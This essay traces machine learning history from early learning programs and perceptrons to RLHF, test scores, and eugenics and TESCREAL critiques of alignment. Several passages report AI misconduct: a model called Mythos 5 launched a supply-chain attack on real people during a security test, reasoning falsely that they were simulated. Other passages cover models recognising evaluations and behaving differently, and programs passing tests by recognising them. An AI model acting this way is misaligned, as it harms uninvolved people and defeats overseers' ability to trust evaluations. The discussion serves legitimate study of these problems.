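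Other methods drop the single score. In Nash learning from human feedback, a model learns to produce answers that people would prefer to those of any rival model. This handles the cycle better than equal scores do, because the model gives A, B and C a third of the time each, and no rival can then win more than half the comparisons. It also picks blue in the colour example. But in the 60/40 split, it still gives everyone the majority's answer. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues object in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) that these methods still maximise an average, which can hide very bad results for a few people. Their version gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and in their tests this did not significantly lower the average. Developers still have to decide which bad outcomes to guard against, and how strongly.

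Training on verifiable rewards departs furthest from this history, because it uses checked answers and needs no raters, Bradley–Terry formula or method of combining preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preference data may become less important as developers rely more on such checks, though they expect human judgements to remain central to safety training and personalisation. The method still assumes that a higher reward means better behaviour. A check on the final answer cannot distinguish sound reasoning from faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, so some developers also train models to score each step. Similarly, a program that passes its tests by recognising them gets the same reward as one that solves the problem, so training will reinforce whichever approach the model uses.

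## What early machine learning was meant to do

Mendon-Plasek (2023), in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, studied three cases from 1950 to 1953 and found that early machine learning researchers valued learning programs for their originality and ability to cope with the unforeseen. These researchers mostly hoped that programs would find solutions nobody had thought of, while people who train models on rewards also worry that such solutions will be unwanted. A critic could use this history against alignment research, much of which aims to prevent behaviour that developers did not foresee.

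### Programs that might surprise their makers

Like Wiener, the British physicist Donald MacKay came to the subject through wartime work on automatic gunfire. In a 1949 report he imagined an "artefact" that would gather facts, draw conclusions and discuss them with people. It would respond whenever a signal plus random noise passed a threshold. MacKay thought the artefact would be predictable and lack imagination with too little noise, and have something like hallucinations with too much. He thought the best design had a strong signal and just enough noise to produce "bright ideas", which the artefact would then follow up logically.

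In a 1951 paper, MacKay listed originality, independence of opinion, and "preferences and prejudices" as marks of a human mind. He thought an artefact could acquire all of them by learning from the results of its own actions. In one of his examples, recognising triangles, a machine that compares each shape with a stored template may fail on shapes its designer did not anticipate. MacKay preferred to imitate a blindfolded person who traces the outline with a finger. This person knows a triangle as a sequence of movements and can recombine those movements to make sense of a new shape. Mendon-Plasek explains that two such artefacts could learn from the same data and describe the world differently. Neither would be objective, because the experience that made an artefact original also made it prejudiced.

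Anthony Oettinger tried similar ideas on a real computer. Having just graduated from Harvard, he spent a year at Cambridge writing programs for the EDSAC, one of the first computers to store its own instructions. His "shopping programme" learned which of several simulated shops stocked an item. He thought it too limited because it did exactly what he had told it to do.

Oettinger's other program had no set task. It took in a number and gave back another, and a person then entered a third number to signal approval or disapproval. Repeated approval built up a habit. Random fluctuations sometimes made the program give an unusual response, which the trainer could reward, and old habits slowly decayed, which left room for new ones. The use of human approval as a training signal is therefore nearly as old as learning programs, although the resemblance to RLHF is not evidence that RLHF descends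 from this work. The program learned only to associate some numbers with others, and Oettinger admitted that he "had hoped for better results".

Andrew and Kathleen Booth, who built computers at Birkbeck College in London, used the term "machine learning" in a 1953 textbook, two years before McCarthy and his colleagues proposed the Dartmouth meeting on "artificial intelligence". The Booths seem to have taken their examples from Oettinger without saying so. They compared training by reward and punishment to teaching a dog, which does not know what its trainer is aiming at, and claimed that one could teach a program that printed random digits to print π instead.

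The Booths argued in the late 1940s that computers should exercise some judgement of their own, because people were too slow to control them. Wiener later treated the same difference in speed as a danger. The Booths also hoped for creativity. They thought the rarest kind consisted of ideas that nobody could deduce from the known data. Their example was a genius who hears that the moon is made of green cheese, examines the claim in detail rather than just accepting or rejecting it, and perhaps discovers a law of nature.

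Oliver Selfridge, an American researcher in pattern recognition, described the underlying problem in 1955 as one of "significance". A program has to pick out the features that matter from a mass of irrelevant detail, and what matters depends on context and experience. For example, the same handwritten mark may be the letter O in a name and a zero in a telephone number. Selfridge hoped that a program that learned what was significant could make good decisions even if its programmer did not understand them well. These researchers were counting on machines to produce something that people had not put in, which Samuel, in his reply to Wiener, said could not happen.

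They were a small group, and MacKay, Oettinger and the Booths soon became better known for other work, but Mendon-Plasek thinks their ideas influenced pattern recognition for the next three decades. This does not fit easily with Jones's account, in which most researchers in that field by the late 1960s cared about whether a network classified things correctly. Both accounts could be true, since a researcher could want correct classifications and still doubt that a score is a fair way to compare machines. But the disagreement is a reason not to assume that machine learning had a single original purpose.

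### How the perceptron learned

The best-known learning machine of the 1950s was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory with money from the US Navy. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) describes a network with three types of unit. Sensory units respond to light. Each association unit receives signals from a random selection of sensory units and fires if their total reaches a threshold. The association units send signals to response units, each of which stands for an answer. Every association unit has a "value" that sets the strength of its signal, and the answer with the strongest total signal wins. The machine learns by changing these values, which work like the weights in a modern neural network. In the simplest version, the value of each active unit that feeds the winning answer increases by 1.

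Suppose that units A, B and C feed the answer "square", that D, E and F feed "circle", and that all six start with a value of 1. A certain square activates A, B, D and E, so both answers get a signal of 2. The experimenter forces the machine to answer "square", and A and B each rise from 1 to 2. Next, a circle activates B, C, E and F. The signal for "square" is now 2 + 1 = 3, against 2 for "circle", so the machine would get this one wrong. The experimenter forces it to answer "circle", which raises E and F to 2. If the experimenter now shows the same figures again without forcing an answer, the machine gets both right:

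| Figure | Signal for "square" | Signal for "circle" |
|---|---|---|
| The square | A + B = 2 + 2 = 4 | D + E = 1 + 2 = 3 |
| The circle | B + C = 2 + 1 = 3 | E + F = 2 + 2 = 4 |

The machine can also deal with squares it has not seen, because a new square will usually activate more of the units that respond to other squares than of those that respond to circles. (The rule that textbooks now call the perceptron rule came a little later. It changes the values only when the machine makes a mistake.)

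In an article for his laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units for each answer, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would have a 0.92 probability of correctly identifying a figure it had seen before and a 0.85 probability of correctly identifying a new one. With endless training, the two probabilities would converge on 0.887.

This perceptron needed an experimenter to force the right answers during training. If left alone, it ended up giving the same answer to everything. Rosenblatt's remedy was to make it forget, a method Oettinger had also used. Rosenblatt had a proof that, if each value decayed in proportion to its size, the machine would sort even a "completely new and unanticipated environment" into meaningful classes without "any human training or control". He meant by this last phrase only that nobody would have to supply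 the answers, though it sounds alarming now. He had not yet built this machine, and his program to simulate it was still running.

### Intuition and the non-rational

Rosenblatt wrote that the brain, and so the perceptron, worked "intuitively, rather than analytically". Lindquist (2026) argues in *Weird A.I.* that the designers of early neural networks deliberately made room for intuition, emotion and non-rational thought, and that historians have missed this because they think of computing as a project of calculation and control. The designers' contemporaries did notice, and in 1958 the cybernetician Stafford Beer complained that Rosenblatt lacked "logical distinctness". Lindquist finds the same outlook in Geoffrey Hinton, who did much to revive neural networks and in 2018 called them "much closer to Freud". Hinton meant that people, and now machines, have a thin film of deliberate reasoning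 over a mass of loose analogies.

This usefully corrects histories that trace AI only to wartime gunnery or Cold War theories of rational choice. But "intuition" can mean several things, and the evidence is much better for some than for others. The perceptron was intuitive in that it reached an answer without following rules about squares. It did so by adding up numbers, though, and neither the sums in the example above nor Rosenblatt's view of them involved emotion. *Perceptron* (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025), a book that mixes verse with biography, reprints a passage from a 1958 *New Yorker* article in which the reporter asked what the machine could not do. "Love," Rosenblatt answered. "Hope. Despair. Human nature, in short." Two years later he described his aim as duplicating human learning or at least understanding it, and left open whether a better way of learning existed.

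Lindquist makes a stronger case when he objects that people still analyse neural networks as if they followed explicit lists of instructions. Developers do not write rules for most of what a large network does, so people have to test it or study its internal states to find out what it will do.

### Wanting surprises and limiting them

MacKay, Oettinger, the Booths and Selfridge wanted machines that would do things their makers had not anticipated. The criticism of alignment that follows from this history is that, if that was the point of building them, it is odd to treat unanticipated behaviour only as a fault to remove. A developer who removed all of it would be left with something like Oettinger's shopping programme.

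Many developers share the hope that a few people had in 1951, since they want AI to discover drugs and prove theorems. So although no one is obliged to share that hope, pointing this out does not adequately answer the criticism.

People can want novel solutions and also want to limit harmful ones, as some early researchers did. They expected the machine to supply ideas and something else to sort the good ones from the bad. Oettinger wrote in a letter that he was trying to find out whether he could give the machine "more freedom, without getting sheer nonsense out of it". MacKay wanted enough noise for inspiration but not enough for insanity. The Booths expected the machine's "human ancillaries" to investigate any new law of nature it came up with.

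It also matters whether a machine only suggests something or also does it, and people can object to a surprising action without opposing originality. The 3-SAT algorithm surprised experts and harmed nobody. Mythos 5 also behaved surprisingly that summer, in a test where the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic explains that internet access was on deliberately, as was standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests at the time, and that the safeguards that come with generally released models were off. An ingenious route through the simulated network would have been a success. Instead, in one run, the model attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test.

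The criticism has more force where the early researchers wanted machines to reinterpret the task itself. According to Mendon-Plasek, the Booths saw an advantage in not being able to say exactly what a problem included, because a learning machine could work that out from its data and results. Mythos 5 also had to work out what its task included, and got it badly wrong. But if developers fixed the scope of every task in advance, they would lose the kind of genius that takes seemingly absurd ideas seriously. A sensible compromise is to let a system propose a new reading of its task but require it to ask before acting on one that affects other people.

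Training can also remove harmless originality by accident, as when an algorithm gives everyone the majority's favourite answer. An unusual answer may be no more dangerous than the popular one, so limiting harm does not require giving everyone the same reply. Developers who want to keep unusual answers have to do so deliberately, for example by rewarding variety.

### Why early researchers distrusted scores

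Developers today usually report a model's quality as the percentage of test questions it gets right. Mendon-Plasek found that, before the 1980s, researchers in pattern recognition rarely justified learning programs this way. They knew that laboratories used different training data, test data and learning methods, so comparing their percentages told them little. If one laboratory's program read 95% of letters correctly and another's read 80%, the first program could still be worse, because it might have been tested on neat capitals and the second on hurried handwriting.

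A shared test would solve that problem but would not answer every objection. Some of the cases that interested these researchers, such as Selfridge's O, had more than one acceptable answer. A list of questions written in advance is also poorly suited to testing how a program responds to something nobody expected. Rosenblatt did calculate probabilities of a correct response, but mainly to show that a perceptron could generalise, so he kept the figures it had seen separate from the new ones.

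Bill Highleyman, an engineer at Bell Labs, supplied an early shared dataset around 1960. He collected the 26 letters and ten digits, hand-printed by each of 50 people, and stored each character as a 12-by-12 grid of black or white squares. He later offered copies to other researchers, who could try their methods on the same 1,800 characters. In the 1980s the American defence research agency DARPA began making the speech-recognition groups it funded compete on the same recordings. By the 2010s, when researchers competed to label photographs from the ImageNet collection, a high score on a shared test had become the usual way to show that a method worked.

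Shared tests were better for ranking models than for predicting how well they would do elsewhere. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and three colleagues made a new ImageNet test, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the old test, but the models that did best on the old test mostly did best on the new one.

If the same is true of safety tests, they may be fairly good evidence that one model is safer than another but much weaker evidence that either is safe enough. A model can also get a perfect score and still have rare, dangerous failures. One that does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 test runs without a failure, but it would do something dangerous about 1,000 times in a million runs of ordinary use.

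### The tanks and the weather

Teachers often illustrate the limits of test scores with a story about the US Army. Researchers train a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. They keep back half of their photographs for testing, and the network sorts these perfectly. But when the army tries it on new photographs, it does no better than chance. Somebody notices that the network had learned to recognise the weather, because all the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without tanks on sunny days.

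*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of this story going back to 1992 and concludes that it probably never happened. In some versions the tanks appear in sunshine, in others under cloud. The network may be meant to tell American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood ones, and may instead learn the angle of the shadows or how the film was developed. The date also varies, from the early days of the perceptron to the 1980s or the Gulf War, and hardly any versions give a source. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart called the story a "legend" in a 1992 article, but a book Hubert published the same year tells it without that word. *Detecting Tanks*, a blog post, rejects a military collection of photographs as a possible origin because the 1992 article came first.

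In the early 1960s Laveen Kanal and his colleagues at Philco did build a system to find tanks in aerial photographs for the army. Kanal recalled that it worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. In an earlier study for the project, the researchers had planned to remove differences in overall brightness from the pictures, so they had thought about the mistake in the story. The story may have begun when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference whether some network had learned the wrong thing.

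Classifiers do make this kind of mistake, even if the tank story is untrue. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, recalled a friend's perceptron that could tell chorales by Bach from those of music students. He looked through the scores and found that the notes printed in one corner of the page were enough to tell them apart. This is better evidence than the tank story because Minsky described something he had seen, though he was speaking decades later and also told a version of the tank story. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays could tell which hospital an image came from, and that they often did worse on images from hospitals outside their training data.

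Some people who tell the tank story add that it doesn't matter whether it is true. An invented example can explain how such a mistake could happen just as well as a real one, but it isn't evidence of how often networks fail or how careless their makers are. In a similar case, researchers deliberately trained a network badly, so that it told wolves from dogs by detecting snow, to find out whether people would notice. A later writer retold this as an accident.

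In the story, the test on the held-back photographs did not catch the problem because those photographs came from the same two days as the rest and had the same flaw. Any test has this weakness if the test data and training data share a feature that will be missing when people use the system.

### Tests that look like tests

The feature that safety tests share may be that they look like tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The figure does not show whether this thought changed the model's behaviour, but it means that the evaluators could hardly ever observe the model without it.

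Anthropic's figure of 43% for the same model covers only cases in which the suspicion shaped a choice, so it is not comparable. According to cheema, the share by that narrower measure had been 32% for Claude Opus 5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

cheema uses the term "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test. Anthropic's written principles for Claude allow it to point out that a situation looks like a test, but ask it to act as if the consequences might be real. Invariance is the property that developers need, and they could measure it by giving a model the same task with and without the signs of a test. If it cheats in 2% of the runs that look like tests and 6% of those that look like real work, the ordinary score understates the problem by a factor of three. The hard part is to make a task that a capable model will take for real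 work.

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the attack on real people by recreating the test in a simulation. They found that Mythos 5 frequently used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar behaviour in models from other companies, but it was strongest in Mythos 5.

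They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is good advice, because a developer might otherwise dismiss any failure on the grounds that the model had identified the situation as a test, and the original incident shows how wrong a model can be about whether it is being tested.

### The argument from past hype

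In July 1958 the *New York Times* ran an article headlined "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", in which Rosenblatt promised that his machine, the perceptron, would "grow wiser as it gains experience". According to Smithsonian Magazine, the perceptron he built was a room-sized device with a grid of 400 light sensors. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes another headline that called it the "Embryo" of a computer that would read. Newspapers also reported that the navy expected such machines to walk, talk and be conscious of their own existence.

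Critics now use this episode to suggest that claims about AI are hype again. In Dartmouth Libraries' *Writing Frank Rosenblatt Back Into AI History*, Dobson compares the perceptron with large language models. He argues that people imagine both as universal machines, and that language models, like the perceptron, cannot do everything people expect of them.

This is literally true, since no system can do everything, but it does not follow that most current claims about AI are exaggerated. The results of 2026 count heavily against that conclusion, and they do not depend on what anyone told a newspaper in 1958 or what AI companies tell newspapers today. That year, AI systems refuted the exponential time hypothesis, helped radiologists find more cancers in a randomised trial, and matched professional forecasters.

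Rosenblatt's forecasts also proved more accurate than the headlines. In the magazine article, he wrote that perceptrons could in principle read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands. He expected later machines to translate speech between languages, write abstracts of scientific papers, and fly and land aircraft. Machines now do all of these things. He was wrong about the timing and about how much the machine would have to change. He thought the next stage might take two years or ten. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs that a simple perceptron cannot learn certain easy distinctions. For example, a perceptron that receives two signals directly cannot learn to respond only when exactly one of them is on. Networks with more layers can learn this, once there is a way to train all the layers.

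People have drawn the wrong lesson from the perceptron's failure before. Dobson and Mosteirin write that in the 1980s and 1990s most people regarded neural networks as a dead end, although researchers were still developing and finding uses for them. Anyone who judged neural networks by their past disappointments at that time would have dismissed the approach that led to today's systems.

The episode is still a good reason to distrust announcements that come without results. If the only evidence for a claim is that a laboratory and its sponsor are excited about it, there is little reason to believe it, because such excitement has often been misplaced. This applies to a company's assurance that its next model will be safe as much as to a promise that it will cure diseases. Rosenblatt opens his article by announcing the "birth" of a machine that can perceive without human training, but he closes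 with the caution such an announcement needs, admitting that speculation about the machine's uses "cannot really be evaluated at this time" and that nobody should expect practical applications soon.

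## Eugenics, transhumanism and the founding of alignment research

Eugenics is the project of improving a population by influencing who has children. Francis Galton named it in 1883 and later that decade developed regression and correlation, which became basic tools of statistics. Critics connect eugenics to AI alignment through these tools, through the idea that intelligence is one general quantity, and through the transhumanists who set up the first organisations to study the dangers of superhuman AI. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Each connection needs its own evidence, although some writers treat them all as a single inheritance. Someone can use regression without believing in intelligence tests, or reject the tests and still be a transhumanist.

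### Galton's families and Pearson's schoolchildren

Galton wanted to measure how far children take after their parents. In 1886 he published the heights of 928 adult children and of their parents, 205 couples in all. He multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with the men's, then averaged each couple. When the parents' average was 3 inches above the norm, the children were only about 2 inches above it. Galton called this "regression towards mediocrity", and statisticians now call the line through such data a regression line. Its slope is

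slope = r × (spread of the children's heights ÷ spread of the parents' averages),

where r is the correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities vary together. In Galton's data r is about 0.46 and the spreads are about 2.5 and 1.8 inches, so the slope is about 0.64. Turning the calculation round gives 0.46 × 1.8 ÷ 2.5, or about 0.33, which means that children 3 inches above the norm had parents only 1 inch above it. Regression therefore can't be a force that drags families down from one generation to the next, since it works equally well backwards in time.

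Karl Pearson, a follower of Galton's, gave the correlation coefficient its standard formula in 1896 and became the first Galton Professor of Eugenics at University College London in 1911. In a 1903 lecture he reported that siblings correlated at about 0.5 both in physical traits such as height and in ability and temperament, as rated by their teachers. He concluded that people inherit their minds just as they inherit their bodies. His figures don't support this, because siblings also share a home, and sometimes a teacher who has already formed a view of the family. In 1925 Pearson and Margaret Moul used measurements of Jewish schoolchildren in London to argue against immigration.

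Pearson's politics affected which people he measured and what he was ready to conclude from a correlation, but not the formula itself. Anyone who doubts his conclusion can apply the same formula to siblings who grew up apart.

Statistical methods link the eugenicists to current AI training, and this link is better documented than those most critics mention. In 1922 Ronald Fisher, who took over the Galton chair in 1933, named the principle of maximum likelihood, which is to choose the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Engineers apply this principle when they minimise −log *p* to train a language model or fit a reward model to people's choices. In 1936 Fisher published a formula in the *Annals of Eugenics* that used four measurements of each flower to distinguish species of iris. Students of machine learning still practise on the data from his 150 flowers.

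Even so, it is hard to find a eugenic motive in the mathematics. Training reduces a model's prediction error in the same way whether the text is a eugenics pamphlet or a reply to one. Before Galton was born, Carl Friedrich Gauss was calculating orbits with least squares, the usual method for fitting a regression line. Prejudice can enter a model through its training text, the labels people attach and the choice of outcome to predict, so researchers have to look for it there.

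### Like with like

A critic could answer that a way of reasoning survived. The media theorist Wendy Chun makes this case in *Discriminating Data* (2021). *An introduction to the history of AI* summarises her as arguing that eugenics and today's classification systems share the logic that "like belongs with like". Sociologists call the tendency of similar people to associate with each other homophily.

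A lender with no repayment record for a new applicant might look up the ten past borrowers who most resemble the applicant. If four of them defaulted, the lender would put the risk at 40%. This figure depends on what counts as resemblance. If postcodes count and the city is segregated, the applicant's score will partly reflect the race of the neighbours. If the lender then refuses the loan, it will never find out whether this applicant would have repaid it.

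Chun is right that somebody has to choose the measure of similarity and that the choice can reproduce segregation. The claim that this way of thinking descends from eugenics is weaker. Everyone who learns from experience expects similar cases to turn out similarly, including a doctor who has seen the same rash before, so the expectation is not evidence of descent from eugenics. Eugenicists also held that people of the same kind *ought* to marry each other. A lender's formula contains no such rule, and a dating site could just as easily learn that talkative people get on with quiet ones. Chun's criticism of later network designers, who treated homophily as a fact of nature, is stronger. The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton coined "homophily" in 1954 along with "heterophily", and tried to explain when each occurs.

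Stark calls the outputs of machine learning "automated conjectures", where a conjecture is an inference from a visible sign to a hidden fact. Stark draws on the historian Carlo Ginzburg, who contrasted such reasoning about particular cases with sciences that study regular, repeatable events. Stark compares machine learning with physiognomy because neither has a theory of what causes the correlations it relies on.

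A conjecture without a theory can still be good if it can be checked. When an algorithm flags a possible cancer in a mammogram, doctors can take a biopsy. No comparable test exists for a system that rates faces for trustworthiness. Its training labels are other people's impressions, so a perfect score would mean only that it predicts those impressions. This is a useful warning about parts of alignment, because a reward model that scores political neutrality has much the same problem. But the problem comes from how the labels were made, so the warning would apply equally if nobody had ever practised physiognomy.

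### Spearman's general factor

The British psychologist Charles Spearman published *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* in 1904. He found that boys at a preparatory school who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. The correlation was 0.83 between classics and French, for example, and 0.64 between English and mathematics. He proposed that every subject draws on one general factor, *g*, as well as on an ability specific to that subject. If subject *i* depends on *g* to a degree aᵢ, the correlation between subjects *i* and *j* is aᵢ × aⱼ. For any four subjects, it follows that

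r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃,

because each product contains all four of the *a*'s. For classics, French, English and mathematics, Spearman's figures give 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which is fairly close.

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern can appear without a general factor. Suppose the mind has thousands of small, independent abilities, and each test draws on a random selection of them. A test that uses 81% of the abilities and one that uses 64% will correlate at about √(0.81 × 0.64), or 0.72. Two tests that depended on *g* to degrees of 0.9 and 0.8 would correlate equally. The correlations were real, but they could not establish that a single thing in the mind produced them.

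Spearman hoped his discovery would have political uses, and in 1912 he and Bernard Hart imagined a minimum score for the right to vote and, above all, for the right to have children. American officials put a similar idea into practice with tests derived from Alfred Binet's, which he had designed to find schoolchildren who needed extra help. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman who had tested at a mental age of nine.

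"General" usually means something different in AI. OpenAI's charter, which Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition concerns how many jobs a system can do and how well, whereas Spearman's *g* concerns why some people score higher than others and so exists only for a group whose scores vary. If ten AI systems each scored exactly 90% on all of 50 tests, they would be very general in something like OpenAI's sense, but without variation in their scores, nobody could calculate the correlations needed to find a *g*. François Chollet instead regards intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so in the ARC puzzles he introduced in 2019, the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

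Researchers have also looked for something like Spearman's factor in AI. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that language models' scores on different tests correlate positively, as the schoolboys' marks did. Thomson's caution applies here because developers give some models far more data and computing power than others, which probably improves most skills at once.

Alignment writers come closest to Spearman when they draw intelligence as a line that runs from a mouse to a village idiot, then Einstein a little further on, and a superintelligence far beyond him. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two of the field's founders, have used such a picture. It can mislead, because a system may be brilliant at one thing and poor at another. Mythos 5, for example, was skilled enough to attack real computers but frequently reasoned badly about whether they were real. The warning about badly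 chosen goals does not depend on placing intelligence on a single line, since Wiener's bottle factory could bankrupt its owner even though it could do only one thing.

### From a mailing list to the laboratories

The links between transhumanism and alignment research are much easier to document, because the same people took part in both. In 1988 the philosopher Max More helped to start the magazine *Extropy*, and its readers formed the first organised transhumanist movement. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both wrote to the movement's mailing list in the 1990s. In 2000 Yudkowsky set up the Singularity Institute to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI. He soon began to fear that such an AI might destroy humanity, and the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned to preventing that.

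Bostrom, a philosopher, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and started the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for many years. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that controlling a superhuman AI would be extremely difficult, and many people in the technology industry read it.

The laboratories had ties to the same circle. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had posted to another of Yudkowsky's mailing lists and spoken at the Singularity Institute's annual conference. Peter Thiel, a donor to the institute, was an early investor in DeepMind. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist later convicted of fraud, put about $500 million into Anthropic. Legg and Dario Amodei were also among the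 researchers who published the 2017 experiments on learning from human preferences with Paul Christiano, so a documented line of people connects the transhumanist lists to RLHF.

Roytburg and Miller explain that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned the philosophers' concerns into a technical agenda with five parts. A person can work on any of these without wanting to become posthuman. The paper illustrated them with a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to (negative side effects) or cover up a mess to get its reward (reward hacking). Its owner cannot inspect every room (scalable oversight), it should not experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

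Others had worried about such machines before the transhumanists did. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* starts from Wiener's 1960 essay, and the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The transhumanists added institutions with money and staff.

### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published the best-known attempt to connect these institutions to eugenics, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, in 2024. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements:

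- transhumanism;
- Extropianism, the movement around More's magazine;
- singularitarianism, the expectation that superhuman AI will soon transform the world;
- Cosmism, whose modern followers hope to spread through space and re-engineer the universe;
- Rationalism, the community Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism, which holds that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

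Torres, who belonged to the longtermist movement for years, explains in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the acronym TESCREAL began as a way to save space. Bostrom alone had ties to nearly every movement it covers, and repeating the full list for each person was unmanageable.

According to Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also called *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres relied on statements by leading figures, investigative reporting about money and organisations, and existing histories of eugenics. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

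1. Eugenicists developed transhumanism in the twentieth century.
2. The other movements are closely connected to transhumanism and share many of its members.
3. They see advanced AI as leading to either utopia or extinction.
4. The prejudices of the early eugenicists, along with their preoccupation with IQ, are still widespread in these movements.
5. These beliefs drive the race to build AGI.
6. Nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, so the race produces unsafe systems. Their costs fall mostly on marginalised people, and companies escape blame by presenting themselves as guardians of humanity's future.

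Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to work on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols".

### Documents and associations

The claim about transhumanism's ancestry is well supported. The biologist Julian Huxley published an essay titled "Transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Bostrom's own 2005 history of the movement includes him among its forerunners. The post *Against TESCREALISM* objects that critics make too much of the fact that a eugenicist used the label first. This objection understates the connection, since Huxley also shared the later movement's hope that humanity would transcend itself.

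The implications of this ancestry are less clear. Gebru and Torres distinguish a first wave of eugenics, which tried to control reproduction across a population, from a second, which aims to alter individuals with new technology. People condemn the first mainly because governments sterilised people by force and ranked races. Defenders of the second call it "liberal eugenics" because parents or patients would choose. Torres replies that such a programme would restrict freedom in practice. That might be true, but Huxley's biography cannot show how people would be pressured to enhance their children, which the argument needs to explain.

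The evidence for continuing prejudice is mostly individual cases, some of them serious. In a 1996 message to the Extropians' list, Bostrom wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023. His book *Superintelligence* also discusses selecting embryos for intelligence, and estimates that choosing the best of ten would add about 11.5 IQ points. Torres cites prominent longtermists who have approved of the work of Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and IQ. These cases establish that such views had a place in the founding circle, but a collection of the worst quotations can't establish that the views are "widespread". The argument in *Superintelligence* about controlling machines also doesn't depend on the embryo estimates.

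Documents support the connection between the movements and the companies, but not the further claim that belief drives the race. Torres tells Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that profit explains half of the picture or less, and that AGI would hardly be discussed today if these movements had never existed. The founders' convictions probably explain why they started such companies when most investors saw no money in it. But the wish to build a generally intelligent machine is older than the movements. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth meeting already supposed that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. And once chatbots had hundreds of millions of users, any company could want to build a better one for profit, without sharing the movements' beliefs.

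### Brennan's reply

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan accepts that the term "TESCREAL" can be useful. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, yet both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that our descendants should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would be obvious to a medieval peasant. Outsiders will understand the disagreement much better if they learn what both sides assume.

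Brennan complains that Torres treats people who share one of these beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. In an FAQ about the term, Torres denied ever claiming that everyone who identifies with one of the letters is a "TESCREAList", and said that effective altruists who work only on poverty or animal welfare are not. This answer is fair, but if the label applies only to people who hold the dangerous beliefs, critics can't use it to show that someone holds them. They have to establish, for each laboratory or funder, which beliefs its leaders hold and what they did because of them.

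Brennan also thinks that Torres mistakes thought experiments for plans. Yudkowsky once asked whether it would be better for one person to be tortured for 50 years or for an unimaginably large number of people to each get a speck of dust in the eye, and chose the torture. Philosophers often discuss equally repellent cases, and few act on them. Brennan concedes that effective altruists, unusually, do act on some of their conclusions, and that this can be dangerous. But 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation in the movement, has consistently told readers not to take harmful jobs for the sake of a greater good.

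The most important of these arguments concerns extinction. In 2013 Bostrom took a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives and calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸). Torres fears that such calculations could justify almost any harm to people alive today. Brennan replies that people who worry about AI expect it soon and think the danger is considerable, so they don't need to rely on tiny probabilities. Even if future people are left out, lowering the risk by one percentage point would save an average of 80 million of the eight billion people now living. Ordinary concern for people alive today is enough to justify alignment research if the risk is that large, but the case depends on the philosophy that Torres criticises if the risk is negligible. The dispute is therefore mostly about the size of the risk,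 on which the history of eugenics provides no evidence.

*Against TESCREALISM* makes this point more bluntly, accusing Torres of the genetic fallacy. The accusation is fair against anyone who dismisses the risk because transhumanists publicised it, but it does not answer Gebru and Torres's claims about present harm, whose truth does not depend on what Huxley believed.

### A genealogy of the critics

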